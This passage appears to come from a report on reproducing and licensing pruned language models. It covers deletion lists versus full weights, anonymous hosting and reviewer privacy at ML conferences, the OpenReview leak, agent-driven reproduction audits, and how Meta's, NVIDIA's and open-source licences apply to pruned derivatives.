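A list of single weights is much longer. The next table gives the sizes for Llama 3.1 8B, with the MiniMax-M2 list for comparison.

| What the authors send | Size | Fits in 100 MB? |
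|---|---|---|
| List of deleted experts, MiniMax-M2 | 2 KB | Yes |
| One bit for each of Llama's 8.03 billion weights | 1.0 GB | No |
| One bit for each weight in the matrices that Wanda prunes | 0.87 GB | No |
| Pattern of zeros after 2:4 pruning | 0.56 GB | No |
| The whole model with half its weights zeroed | 16 GB | No |

The third row is smaller than the second because Wanda prunes only about 7 billion of the 8 billion weights. The 2:4 pattern takes less space because there are only six ways to choose two weights out of four, and recording which one was used takes about 2.6 bits, compared with four bits for marking each weight separately. File compression would not shrink the half-zeroed model much, since its zeros follow no regular pattern.

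Authors who prune a model with Wanda can send the pruning code and calibration texts instead of the pruned weights. Wanda never changes the weights it keeps, so anyone with the original model can use these to work out which weights to zero. The 128 calibration passages for the half-zeroed Llama take up about 1 MB at four bytes per token, and the pruning run took less than three minutes. Small numerical differences between chips or software versions may change whether a few borderline weights are zeroed, so the copy could differ slightly from the authors' model.

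A list of deletions is not enough to rebuild a model if the remaining weights also changed. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones, so for a half-zeroed Llama the authors would have to send about 3.5 billion adjusted values, or 7 GB, as well as the pattern of zeros. Merging experts also creates new weights, as does the distillation that NVIDIA used to repair its Minitron models. Quantizing after pruning changes the stored numbers too. A reviewer can repeat a simple rounding rule, but needs the same texts and software to repeat rounding that depends on calibration data, as in Cao's version of MiniMax-M2.

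A short list fits within the upload limit, but reviewers may still lack the hardware to run the model. To check the pruned MiniMax-M2, a reviewer would first have to download the full original, about 230 GB, and then find a machine that can run the pruned version. Authors can make checking easier by including a smaller pruned model in the study, or by putting the model's answers to the test questions in the ZIP file so that reviewers can at least recompute the scores.

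### Hosting the weights anonymously

Authors whose method changes the remaining weights need a download link. The simplest way to get one is to open a new account under an invented name on Hugging Face or a similar site. *Sharing Code in a Double-blind Way with Software-Heritage* (Guilloteau, 2025) criticises this approach for code because it requires a new user account and loses the history of changes. For weights, the larger risk is in the files, because a configuration file may contain the path of the folder where someone saved the model, and that path may include a user name. The account owner can also replace the files after the deadline, which ICML's rule requiring an unchanged branch is meant to prevent.

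*Anonymous Github* shows visitors an existing repository through another server. It hides the repository's owner and name, and it can remove identifying words from file names and text. The server stores both the original and the anonymous version, so authors have to trust whoever runs it. They can avoid this by running the program on their own computer to produce an anonymous ZIP file. The service suits code and deletion lists better than weights, since GitHub does not accept ordinary files larger than 100 MB. Guilloteau adds that its links do not last.

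Saeed's *Anonymous HF* describes a similar service for models, a website that takes the address of a Hugging Face branch and returns an anonymous link. When a reviewer opens the link, the files pass from Hugging Face through the service, which hides the repository's owner. Authors still have to remove their names from the model card and configuration files themselves. The download also depends on the service relaying every gigabyte and staying online for months. If the authors have published the same files under their own names, anyone can identify them by comparing checksums.

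Guilloteau recommends Software Heritage, a permanent public archive of source code. Its full links include the original repository's address and a reference to a particular saved version. If an author shares only the first part of the link, visitors see the code without its authors' names or dates. But the archive still holds the full record, and the original repository may be public, so a determined reader could try to identify the authors by searching for a distinctive line of code. This option, too, suits the pruning script and the deletion list, not large weight files.

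None of these tools can stop a reviewer who wants to find out who wrote a paper. The developers of *Anonymous Github* argue that anonymity covers only the paper and its online appendix, and that a reviewer who searches the web for passages from them is deliberately trying to break that anonymity.

### Protecting the reviewer

Peer reviewers must also stay anonymous to authors, but an author who gates a model's downloads during review could learn who the reviewers are. Hugging Face gives the owner of a gated repository the username and email address of each person who requests access, even if approval is automatic. The owner of an ordinary public repository can see how many times the model was downloaded, but not by whom.

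ICLR tells authors who link to a demonstration, such as a video, to make sure that the host does not track visitors, because the records could reveal a reviewer's identity. A paper whose link breaks this rule may be rejected. The rule mentions demonstrations, not weights, but a gated model would also track the people who request access. ICML has the same concern about shortened links in authors' replies, since link-shortening services can log a reviewer's IP address. A gated link would also be hard to reconcile with the anonymous browsing that NeurIPS requires.

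A deletion list avoids this problem because the reviewer downloads nothing from the authors. If the original model is gated, the reviewer's details go to its publisher, such as Meta for the Llama models.

### Licence notices in anonymous code

Under ICML's 2026 instructions for anonymising code, "author names and licenses should be removed." Taken literally, this conflicts with the licences of the software and models that most pruning projects build on. The common MIT licence, for example, lets people copy and change a program only if they keep its copyright notice and the text of the licence.

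Most of the conflict disappears if the anonymity rules are read as requiring authors to remove only their own copyright line and leave other people's notices in place. ICML's *Does submitted code need to be anonymized?*, an undated answer to authors' questions, asks them to remove their names, their institutions and "any licenses that reveal such information". ICML's 2019 rules also mentioned licences that reveal the authors' organisation. A notice that names MiniMax reveals only that the authors used something of MiniMax's, as thousands of others could have done.

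The narrower reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a reviewer can't learn who wrote the paper from a stranger's copyright notice. A difficult case remains when the authors work for the company named in the notice. The company can agree to leave out its own notice during review, but it cannot agree on behalf of others whose code is in the same file.

Authors who delete every licence to avoid ICML's automatic rejection of non-anonymous papers could later breach the licences on other people's work. When ICML accepts a paper, it publishes the original supplementary files on OpenReview, and authors cannot attach a corrected set to the final version. A ZIP file submitted without its licence notices would therefore become public without them. According to the undated answer, submitted code will stay private, which would make the missing notices matter much less, but the 2026 instructions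 contradict this.

Authors can avoid most of this by leaving other people's code and weights out of the ZIP file. A script can download the original model and software from their own pages, with the licences intact, and then apply the authors' changes. For example, a list of deleted experts contains none of the original developer's material.

These details may change soon. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announces the next call for papers, with a deadline of 22 January 2027. Groups preparing to submit need to check the new rules.

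### What NeurIPS asks of a public release

Licences matter again once authors release a model under their own names. NeurIPS asks in its code of ethics that researchers who release a model provide a licence that includes the model's intended use and limitations, and document the model in a structured form, such as a model card. It also wants outsiders to have what they need to examine the work, including the code, software versions, settings and weights.

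For models with a high risk of misuse, NeurIPS asks for safeguards that allow controlled use. Its example is requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access, which gating can do. However, gating a model during review would expose the reviewers' identities. A group that needs a gate can wait until the review is over, or use a deletion list in the meantime.

NeurIPS does not define "high risk", and its guidance is hard to apply to compression. A pruned model arguably adds no risk, because the original is already public and usually more capable. But pruning lets more people run the model, a danger that Lasby and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement. Compression might also weaken a model's refusals, in which case the original's safety record would not apply to the compressed version. NeurIPS does not specifically require a safety test.

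Cerebras submitted REAP to ICLR, so the NeurIPS guidance did not apply to it. The model card for the pruned MiniMax-M2 would have only partly met that guidance, because it leaves out the calibration data. The base model's terms also affect how much a group may add to a licence.

NeurIPS reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, whose members comment on it but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, and NeurIPS may revoke a publication if its authors violated the code. ICLR relies more on authors' judgement and recommends an ethics statement of up to one page for papers that raise ethical questions.

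### REAP's names were public during the review

The authors of REAP did not need any of the anonymous hosting tools to reach the public. ICLR's timetable for 2026 shows how their release overlapped with the review:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Deadline for papers |
| Mid-October 2025 | Named preprint, code and first pruned models |
| 11 November 2025 | Date for releasing the reviews |
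| 3 December 2025 | Planned end of the public discussion |
| 22 January 2026 | Planned date for decisions |

The named release appeared about three weeks after the deadline and four weeks before the reviews were due. Anyone reviewing the paper in late October could have found its authors by searching for the method's name.

ICLR allows authors to post a paper on the preprint server arXiv during review, even if it is almost identical to the submission, as long as the submission does not identify the preprint as their own. A preprint does not break ICLR's rule against submitting the same paper twice, because ICLR does not count work on a site without peer review as already published. Its guide covers preprints but not named checkpoints, though a checkpoint page reveals nothing that is not already in the named preprint.

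NeurIPS has a similar rule and explains that a preprint gives authors a public date for their work and lets other researchers use it promptly. Without such a rule, the REAP group would have had to keep its method private for the 120 days between the deadline and the planned decision, while others working on the same problem could publish first. ICLR has since shortened the wait to 84 days for 2027.

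NeurIPS may treat "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review as a violation, but it does not say how this differs from ordinary publicity. Cerebras published an announcement and a collection of models alongside its preprint. A company that did the same during a NeurIPS review could not be sure that it was allowed.

Under such rules, anonymity depends on whether authors publish early and whether reviewers look for their work. It can still help authors who do not publish early, such as students at little-known universities who fear that a reviewer will judge them by their affiliation. It also means that the paper itself does not show reviewers a name. It offers little protection against bias for or against a company that has publicly announced the same work. NeurIPS asks reviewers not to look for preprints, but does not treat coming across one as a conflict of interest. Reviewers chosen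 for their knowledge of pruning are especially likely to come across a preprint of a pruning paper.

Authors can reveal their identities by posting a preprint, but the rules allow no equivalent for reviewers, whose anonymity they protect more strictly. That protection failed midway through the same review cycle.

### The OpenReview leak

On the morning of 27 November 2025, someone told ICLR about a fault in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then, according to ICLR (2025), people had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference's papers, and were sharing them online. The next day the organisers found that one person had posted comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers.

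The organisers became aware of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed, intimidated and offered bribes to reviewers. Some reports suggested that people might have known about the fault since 11 November, in which case the interference could have begun at any point in the discussion.

ICLR froze the discussion and restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period. It also gave each paper a new area chair, so that nobody with the leaked data would know whom to approach. The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would create too much work. They banned the person who had shared the names widely. They expected to send out decisions by 26 January, four days later than planned.

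Restoring the old scores also removed legitimate changes, such as any increase authors had won by giving reviewers a private link to their code or weights during the discussion. The new area chair could still read the exchange and take it into account. The leak could reveal little about authorship when authors had already published under their own names, as the REAP group had. It was a greater danger to the reviewers, whose names were supposed to stay secret.

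### After acceptance

Once a paper is accepted, its authors no longer need to be anonymous, so they lose the main excuse for not sharing. NeurIPS says they should then replace anonymous links with named ones. ICML asks authors who refer to code or data in the final version to put it in a lasting repository. Neither conference makes publishing weights a condition of acceptance.

Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv organised a large-scale drive to reproduce the papers of ICML 2026, in which volunteers directed AI coding agents. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, they chose this task because many AI papers come without code or are hard to reproduce. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) gives the dates as 15 July to 2 August. Participants published a log of each attempt, and an automated judge checked the logs claim by claim.

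Abid reports the results for Hugging Face in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and produced 6,816 logs. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, they found at least one false or disputed claim. Many of the other attempts were inconclusive, often because the agents lacked something the authors had not released or could test only at a small scale.

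The 51% counts every paper with at least one verified claim, so it is not the share of papers that are sound. A paper with no verified claims may have been too expensive to test. The findings of error are also uncertain, because independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. However, authors whom the organisers contacted confirmed several other problems and began to make corrections. In one paper, the padding tokens that fill out short texts had distorted the evaluation, which a reader would have been unlikely to notice from the paper alone.

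*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 reports of problems that people had posted on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. In more than half of the reports, the code did not crash, but the released material did not match the paper's description. For example, a setting was wrong or a checkpoint was missing.

The researchers then gave AI agents each paper and its code, hid the users' reports and asked the agents to predict, without running anything, what would go wrong. For the 280 papers from ICLR 2026, the best agent found a problem related to at least one real report in 89.7% of cases, and exactly the reported problem in 59.7%. A run cost $1.26 on average. When the code already contained the authors' fix for a reported problem, the agent wrongly raised that problem in 3.5% of cases. Authors could therefore run such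 a check before submitting and catch a missing file cheaply. The agents had more trouble finding faults that appear only when the code runs, which would usually include damage from pruning.

Li and colleagues selected papers that already had complaints, so their study cannot show how common the problems are. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues give a better idea in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, which used an AI system to examine 100 papers chosen at random from those that reported experiments. Code was available for 87 of them, but only 8 had code that the system could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 1.7% of them incorrect.

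The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC, 2026) is an official NeurIPS track this year and will present 16 papers in Sydney on 10 December.

The information needed to reproduce an expert-pruned model can be very small. Cerebras left its pruned version of Kimi-K2 out of its collection, but a list of the deleted experts would take up a few kilobytes, and other researchers could use it to rebuild that version from Moonshot's original files.

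## Which licence covers a pruned Llama: NVIDIA's Minitron

Pruned weights are part of a model that somebody else usually trained, and anyone who publishes them usually needs that developer's permission. In August 2024 NVIDIA published two pruned models. It had cut Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters, and Mistral NeMo 12B, which it had built with the French company Mistral, to about 8 billion. Meta had released its model under a licence it wrote itself, and Mistral had used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. NVIDIA put its own licence on both pruned models.

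### How NVIDIA made the models

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues had developed the method on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They ran 1,024 text samples through the model, measured how strongly each attention head, neuron and channel responded, and deleted those that responded least. To score a layer, they removed it and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They then retrained the smaller model by distillation to recover accuracy.

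The 8-billion-parameter Minitron needed 94 billion training tokens, a fortieth of the 3.8 trillion that NVIDIA had used for an earlier model of that size. For the whole family of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, computation fell only 1.8-fold, because NVIDIA still had to train the largest model in full. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training all three models on the same text would take 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 units, 1.8 times the 15 needed for the largest alone.

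NVIDIA did not have the training data for Llama or Mistral NeMo. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* that the original models were poor teachers on unfamiliar text. The team therefore first fine-tuned each one on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data. The table gives the models' scores before chat training.

| | Llama, narrowed | Llama, layers cut | Mistral NeMo, narrowed |
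|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 8 → 4.5 | 8 → 4.5 | 12.2 → 8.4 |
| Channels per layer | 4,096 → 3,072 | unchanged | 5,120 → 4,096 |
| Layers | 32 | 32 → 16 | 40 |
| Distillation tokens (billions) | 94 | 94 | 380 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.3 → 60.5 | 65.3 → 58.7 | 69.0 → 69.5 |
| GSM8K (%) | 48.6 → 41.2 | 48.6 → 16.8 | 56.4 → 58.5 |

Sreenivas and colleagues report a 150-fold saving in training tokens for Llama, comparing their 94 billion with the 15 trillion Meta used. That figure excludes the tokens they used to prepare the teacher. Including them brings the saving closer to 80-fold, and it still depends on Meta having done the original training.

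### What Meta requires

Meta's licence, given in full on the *Llama 3.1 8B* page, lets people use, copy, change and distribute the "Llama Materials", meaning the weights, code and documentation or any portion of them. Meta repeatedly uses the term "derivative works" but never defines it. The missing definition hardly matters for most pruned models, because the duties that apply to derivative works also apply to any product, including another AI model, that contains any of the Llama Materials.

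A group that publishes a pruned Llama 3.1 must:

- give recipients a copy of Meta's agreement;
- include a notice file with Meta's copyright sentence;
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation;
- begin the model's name with "Llama";
- follow Meta's acceptable use policy.

The naming rule also applies to a model that contains none of Meta's weights, if its makers trained it on text generated by Llama and then distributed it. The name of the pruned Llama of June 2026, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Wanda unstructured_50*, begins with "Meta-Llama", which does not strictly comply with the rule, though Meta had used the same prefix for the original.

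The use policy forbids people to use Llama, or let others use it, for purposes such as weapons, malware or military work. It also forbids them to hide known dangers of their AI system from end users. If a group releasing a pruned model found that pruning had made it refuse fewer harmful requests, the group would arguably have to disclose this. But Meta does not require groups to test for this change, and a group that didn't test for it would have no known danger to disclose.

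A company needs a separate licence from Meta to use Llama 3.1 if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2024, the month before the model came out. Companies that grew past that threshold later are unaffected. The same condition applies to the pruned version, even when a company downloads it from NVIDIA. It does not apply to a company that receives the model inside a finished product.

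The Llama 3 licence barred users from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 and its derivatives. Meta dropped this ban for Llama 3.1, as the line-by-line comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Under the older licence, a group could have repaired a pruned Llama by distillation only if the pruned model counted as a derivative.

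Meta added a ban on intentionally removing safety measures to the use policy for Llama 3.2. The ban would not cover a group that weakened a model's refusals by accident. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps the notice file and the 700-million threshold. But its use policy does not license multimodal models to people or companies based in the European Union, and all the Llama 4 models are multimodal. A laboratory based there therefore has no permission from Meta to prune Llama-4-Scout, one of the models in the REAP paper.

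### What NVIDIA requires

NVIDIA (2024) released its pruned models under a licence dated June 2024. The licence treats every modification as a "Derivative Model", which people may distribute under their own terms. Anyone who distributes NVIDIA's model itself must include the agreement and a short notice. A further pruned version would still contain part of NVIDIA's model, so it is safest to include both. The 2024 text has no clause on safety guardrails.

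By April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) had added a guardrail clause. Anyone who bypassed or disabled a safety guardrail in a model, or reduced its "efficacy", automatically lost the right to use that model. Intent did not matter, so a group that pruned an NVIDIA model and unknowingly weakened its refusals could have lost its licence. It is unclear, though, whether a trained habit of refusing counts as a guardrail, because the clause also lists encryption and authentication, which are separate mechanisms.

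By October, NVIDIA (2025) had relaxed the rule to let users weaken a guardrail if they replaced it with a substantially similar one that suited their purpose. For example, a company might run a pruned model behind a separate filter that blocks harmful requests. The change helps a company with its own product more than a group that only publishes weights, because the group cannot make downloaders use the filter.

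In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which is modelled closely on Apache 2.0 and does not contain the clause. The licence is also irrevocable, although users still lose it if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model.

The terms for the 2024 Minitron models contain none of these later clauses. The pruned Llama's model card links to the June 2024 file by name in its metadata. NVIDIA reserved the right to update that agreement to comply with legal requirements, and users must then accept the new text or stop using the model.

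### Both licences apply to the pruned Llama

NVIDIA credited the original licences differently on different models:

| Checkpoint | Made from | Terms on NVIDIA's page |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron-4B-Base | NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B | NVIDIA's licence |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base | Mistral NeMo 12B | NVIDIA's licence, with Apache 2.0 as additional terms |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA's licence |
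| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B-v1.1 | The pruned Llama above | NVIDIA's licence, the Llama 3.1 licence and "Built with Llama" |

The first model, NVIDIA's *Minitron-4B-Base*, raises no licensing difficulty because NVIDIA trained the original model itself, though the licence file in the repository is empty. The page for *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base* (2024) names both NVIDIA's and Mistral's licences.

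On the card for its pruned Llama, *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base*, NVIDIA says the model comes from Llama 3.1 8B but names only its own licence. NVIDIA followed Meta's naming rule and put Meta's copyright sentence in the notice file (NVIDIA, 2024). But the repository has no LICENSE file, and "Built with Llama" appears neither on the card nor in NVIDIA's blog post explaining the method.

This does not prove a breach, because NVIDIA may have displayed the phrase elsewhere or had a separate agreement with Meta. But someone who read only the card could easily conclude that Meta's conditions no longer applied. Sreenivas and colleagues reinforce that impression by calling the licence "permissive", which is fair for NVIDIA's terms but not for Meta's use policy and user threshold.

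NVIDIA could not have removed Meta's conditions by choosing a different licence. Meta's permission is non-transferable and does not include a right to sublicense, so each user has to get it from Meta by accepting Meta's agreement. NVIDIA can license only its own changes, which Meta agrees belong to NVIDIA. A user of the pruned Llama therefore has to satisfy both licences and follow the stricter rule where they differ.

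NVIDIA took the same view in May 2025. Its page for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B-v1.1* (2025), a reasoning model the company made by training the pruned Llama further, lists both licences. By then NVIDIA had also added a clause to its own licence that keeps other companies' components under their original terms.

### Terms on other models

Llama is no longer the obvious model to prune. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Many Chinese developers use MIT, Apache 2.0 or a modified MIT licence, all of which impose much lighter requirements on a releasing group than Meta's Llama terms.

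Western developers have also loosened their terms in 2026. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April, after releasing earlier Gemma models under its own, more restrictive terms. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the same Apache licence in August, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had distilled from a larger one, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Groups cannot assume that a developer uses the same terms for all its models. In October, Meta announced a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes that release as conditional. Alibaba likewise published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 but had used its own licence for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

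This table gives the main duties of a group that publishes a pruned version:

| Terms on the original | What to include | Credit | Main limits on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1) | Copyright notice and licence | None beyond the notice | None |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Copyright notice and licence, with the added clause | Large commercial products must display "Kimi K2" | None |
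| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | Licence, existing notices and a statement in each changed file | None beyond the notices | Users who sue over patents in the model lose their patent licence |
| Qwen licence (Qwen2.5-72B) | Licence, notice file and a statement of changes | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users need permission |
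| Gemma terms (Gemma 3 and earlier) | Terms, notice file and a statement of changes | None beyond the notice | Google's use policy, which the group must make binding on its own users |
| Llama 3.1 | Agreement and notice file | "Built with Llama" and a name that begins with "Llama" | Meta's use policy and the 700-million threshold |
| NVIDIA, June 2024 | Agreement and notice file | None beyond the notice | No illegal uses |
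| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Agreement and notice file | None beyond the notice | NVIDIA's ethics terms and the guardrail clause |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | Agreement and existing notices | None beyond the notices | No use policy |

Groups can easily overlook Apache 2.0's requirement to mark changed files. Pruning usually changes every weight file, and most weight formats have no obvious place for a human-readable notice, so a group would normally state the changes on the model card or in a separate file.

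Moonshot's added clause for Kimi K2 applies to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It explicitly covers derivative works, so a company whose product exceeds either threshold must display the name "Kimi K2" even if it uses a pruned version. The group releasing the pruned model does not have to display anything, but it should keep the clause in the licence file so that large users know about it.

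Cerebras names MiniMax's modified MIT licence on the model card for its pruned MiniMax-M2 but does not explain how it differs from the ordinary MIT licence, so a company has to read the licence file to find out what it must do.

### Does copyright protect weights?

A developer can set conditions only if people need its permission. Copyright is the most likely reason they would, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights. Meta licenses its "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama without specifying which rights it has.

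The argument for copyright protection is that the people who build a model choose its design, select and mix the training texts, and decide which answers to reward. A developer can compare the model to compiled software, which is also produced by a machine but has copyright protection because it carries over what programmers wrote.

Opponents answer that training, unlike compiling, does not translate anything the developers wrote. An optimisation procedure, rather than a person, sets each of the billions of weights. American copyright law requires a human author and some creativity, and hard work or expense is not enough. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because it lacked creativity. The law also excludes methods of operation, and weights arguably serve only to make a program work.

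The European Union has a separate right for databases that required a substantial investment. This right fits weights badly, because the Court of Justice has held that investment in collecting existing data counts but investment in creating new data does not. The entries in a protected database must also be independent of one another, and a single weight means nothing on its own. Trade secret law does not protect weights once a developer has published them.

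If copyright does protect weights, most pruned models would clearly need permission as partial copies, whether or not a court also called them derivative works. REAP and Wanda, for example, do not change the weights they keep, so the pruned file contains an exact copy of a large part of the original.

The Minitron models are harder to classify because NVIDIA trained them on at least 94 billion tokens after pruning, which probably changed nearly all the remaining weights. NVIDIA could argue that the models retain no recognisable expression from the original. Meta could reply that NVIDIA began with a copy and that the final models still depend on it.

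NVIDIA's own experiments support Meta's factual point. When Muralidharan and colleagues pruned Nemotron-4 15B to 8 billion parameters and retrained it briefly, its prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was about 2.05. A model of the same size that started from random weights had an error of 3.95 after the same amount of training. The retained weights preserved much of what the original had learned. But copyright protects expression, and a court might decide that what the model had learned is purely functional.

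Apache 2.0 defines a derivative work as one whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship", and NVIDIA copied that definition in 2026. A list of experts that an algorithm chose for deletion may not meet that standard. The releasing group would still have to follow the licence, because its conditions also cover modified copies of the original.

The same doubt applies to the releasing group's own rights. If an algorithm made all the changes, the group may have no copyright in the pruned model, even if the original developer does. Any restrictions the group added would then have little legal basis, which is a good reason to pass on the original licence unchanged.

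### What a contract can do without copyright

Meta and NVIDIA both wrote their licences as agreements that people accept by using or distributing the model. Such an agreement might be enforceable even if copyright does not protect the weights. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence on a disc of telephone listings against a man who had put the listings online, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings.

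Other courts have been less willing to let contracts restrict copying in the way copyright does. Genius, a lyrics website that did not own the copyright in the lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. In 2022 a different appeals court rejected the claim because federal copyright law overrode it. Neither decision binds the courts of California, which have jurisdiction over disputes under Meta's licence.

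A contract is also weaker than copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. Copyright would let Meta act against anyone who copied Llama without permission, even if they had never dealt with Meta. With only a contract, Meta could sue NVIDIA for breaking its terms but would find it much harder to pursue a stranger who had downloaded the model from somebody else.

NVIDIA's omission would make it hard for Meta to show that users of the pruned model had agreed to Meta's use policy. People must log in and review the conditions to get Llama 3.1 from Meta's page. NVIDIA's page for the pruned model has no such step, and the card names only NVIDIA's licence. American courts are reluctant to hold people to terms they had no clear notice of, so the sentence in the notice file would help Meta only with users who had seen it.

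Without copyright, the simplest licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, would probably lose most of their legal force. They give permission on certain conditions, and a person who doesn't need permission can ignore those conditions unless a court treats the licence as a contract. Trademark law would still apply, so a company could not mislead customers by selling an unrelated model as "Llama".

### Publishing only the differences

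Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023 and did not let them redistribute it. Researchers who had fine-tuned the model found a way to share their work without publishing Meta's weights. The makers of two early chatbots based on it, Alpaca at Stanford University and Vicuna from the research group LMSYS, published the difference between each new weight and the old one:

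difference = new weight − original weight

Only people who already had LLaMA could use the file, by adding the differences to LLaMA's weights to obtain the chatbot. The file was as large as the full model, and it was never clear whether Meta's terms allowed its release, because the researchers had used Meta's weights to calculate every number in it.

This method does not work for a model pruned with Wanda. Where pruning sets a weight to zero, the difference is minus the original weight, so anyone can recover that weight by reversing the sign. A difference file for the half-zeroed Llama would reveal about 3.5 billion of Meta's weights exactly and would be blank only where pruning kept the original values. Releasing only a map of which weights were set to zero avoids this problem.

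To release the narrowed Minitron as a set of differences from Llama's weights, NVIDIA would first have had to publish a list of the channels it kept, because matrices of different sizes cannot be subtracted. The differences for the remaining 4.5 billion weights would take up about 9 GB, the same as the model itself.

Publishing only the differences from a model's original weights became rare after July 2023, when Meta allowed people to distribute Llama 2 and its derivative works if they included the agreement and a notice. Groups could then upload a complete model, so users no longer had to obtain the original and combine the files. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences also allow people to distribute derivatives. Publishing differences is now useful mainly for models whose developers share the weights but forbid others to redistribute them.

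### Are restrictions on use worth having?

Supporters of use restrictions want developers to have grounds for action against a harmful use before legislatures address it, and they want ordinary companies to know where the limits are. They do not expect the restrictions to stop a determined criminal. Such restrictions can also extend to later users of a model. BigScience, the research project that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, required anyone who shared a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

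Critics point out that a developer cannot see what people do with weights on their own computers. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any military use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back and had no practical way to enforce its ban. A few days later, Meta announced that it would waive the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

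Broad restrictions may also discourage legitimate work. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids using it for malware, and a cautious university might decide that this also rules out research on malware defence. The Open Source Initiative does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) accordingly notes that Llama 3.1 lacks a recognised open licence.

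Pruning makes enforcement even harder, because more people can run a smaller model on their own machines, where no hosting company can notice misuse. The restrictions are most likely to influence companies that have lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect. That influence can be valuable because such companies serve models to many people, but the restrictions give little protection against anonymous users who intend harm.

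A guardrail clause could also give a group releasing a compressed model a reason to test whether pruning had weakened the model's refusals. None of the licences in the table directly requires this test. The clause in NVIDIA's April 2025 licence came closest, since a group that skipped the test risked losing its licence without knowing. That clause applied only to models under NVIDIA's licence, and NVIDIA left it out of its new terms a year later.

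## What audits found about licences passed down the chain

NVIDIA's model card for its pruned Llama lists NVIDIA's licence but not Meta's. Between September 2025 and July 2026, a group at Queen's University in Canada published three audits of how often licence information goes missing or changes as people build on each other's work.

The audits differ in whether they measure licence labels, licence texts or compliance. A label is a short tag in a model card's metadata, such as "apache-2.0". The licence text gives permission and sets the conditions. Compliance means doing what the text requires, such as passing on a copyright notice or respecting a ban on commercial use. A model can have a correct label but no licence text, and a publisher who supplies both can still break the conditions.

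### Applications that use models

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They searched GitHub for Python code that named any of 9,112 popular models, then checked that the code loaded the model it named. They found 136,375 software projects that between them used 6,999 of these models, and identified the projects' licences with a scanning program.

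They defined a conflict as one licence requiring something that the other forbids, and drew up a table of compatible licences. AI-specific licences, such as Meta's Llama terms, commonly require applications to include the original terms, so the table treats permissive licences, such as MIT, as incompatible with them.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's licence by this test. The rate for links between a dataset and a model was 17.5%. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects by choosing a different licence for the project.

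Of the violations in projects, 84.9% involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a project with a permissive one. Without these cases, the violation rate would be 5.3% instead of 35.5%. When the researchers checked the same links against the European Union's compatibility table, they found violations in only 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. They argue that these tables leave out the duties in AI-specific licences. The criticism is fair, but it means that most of the 35.5% depends on one reading of those duties.

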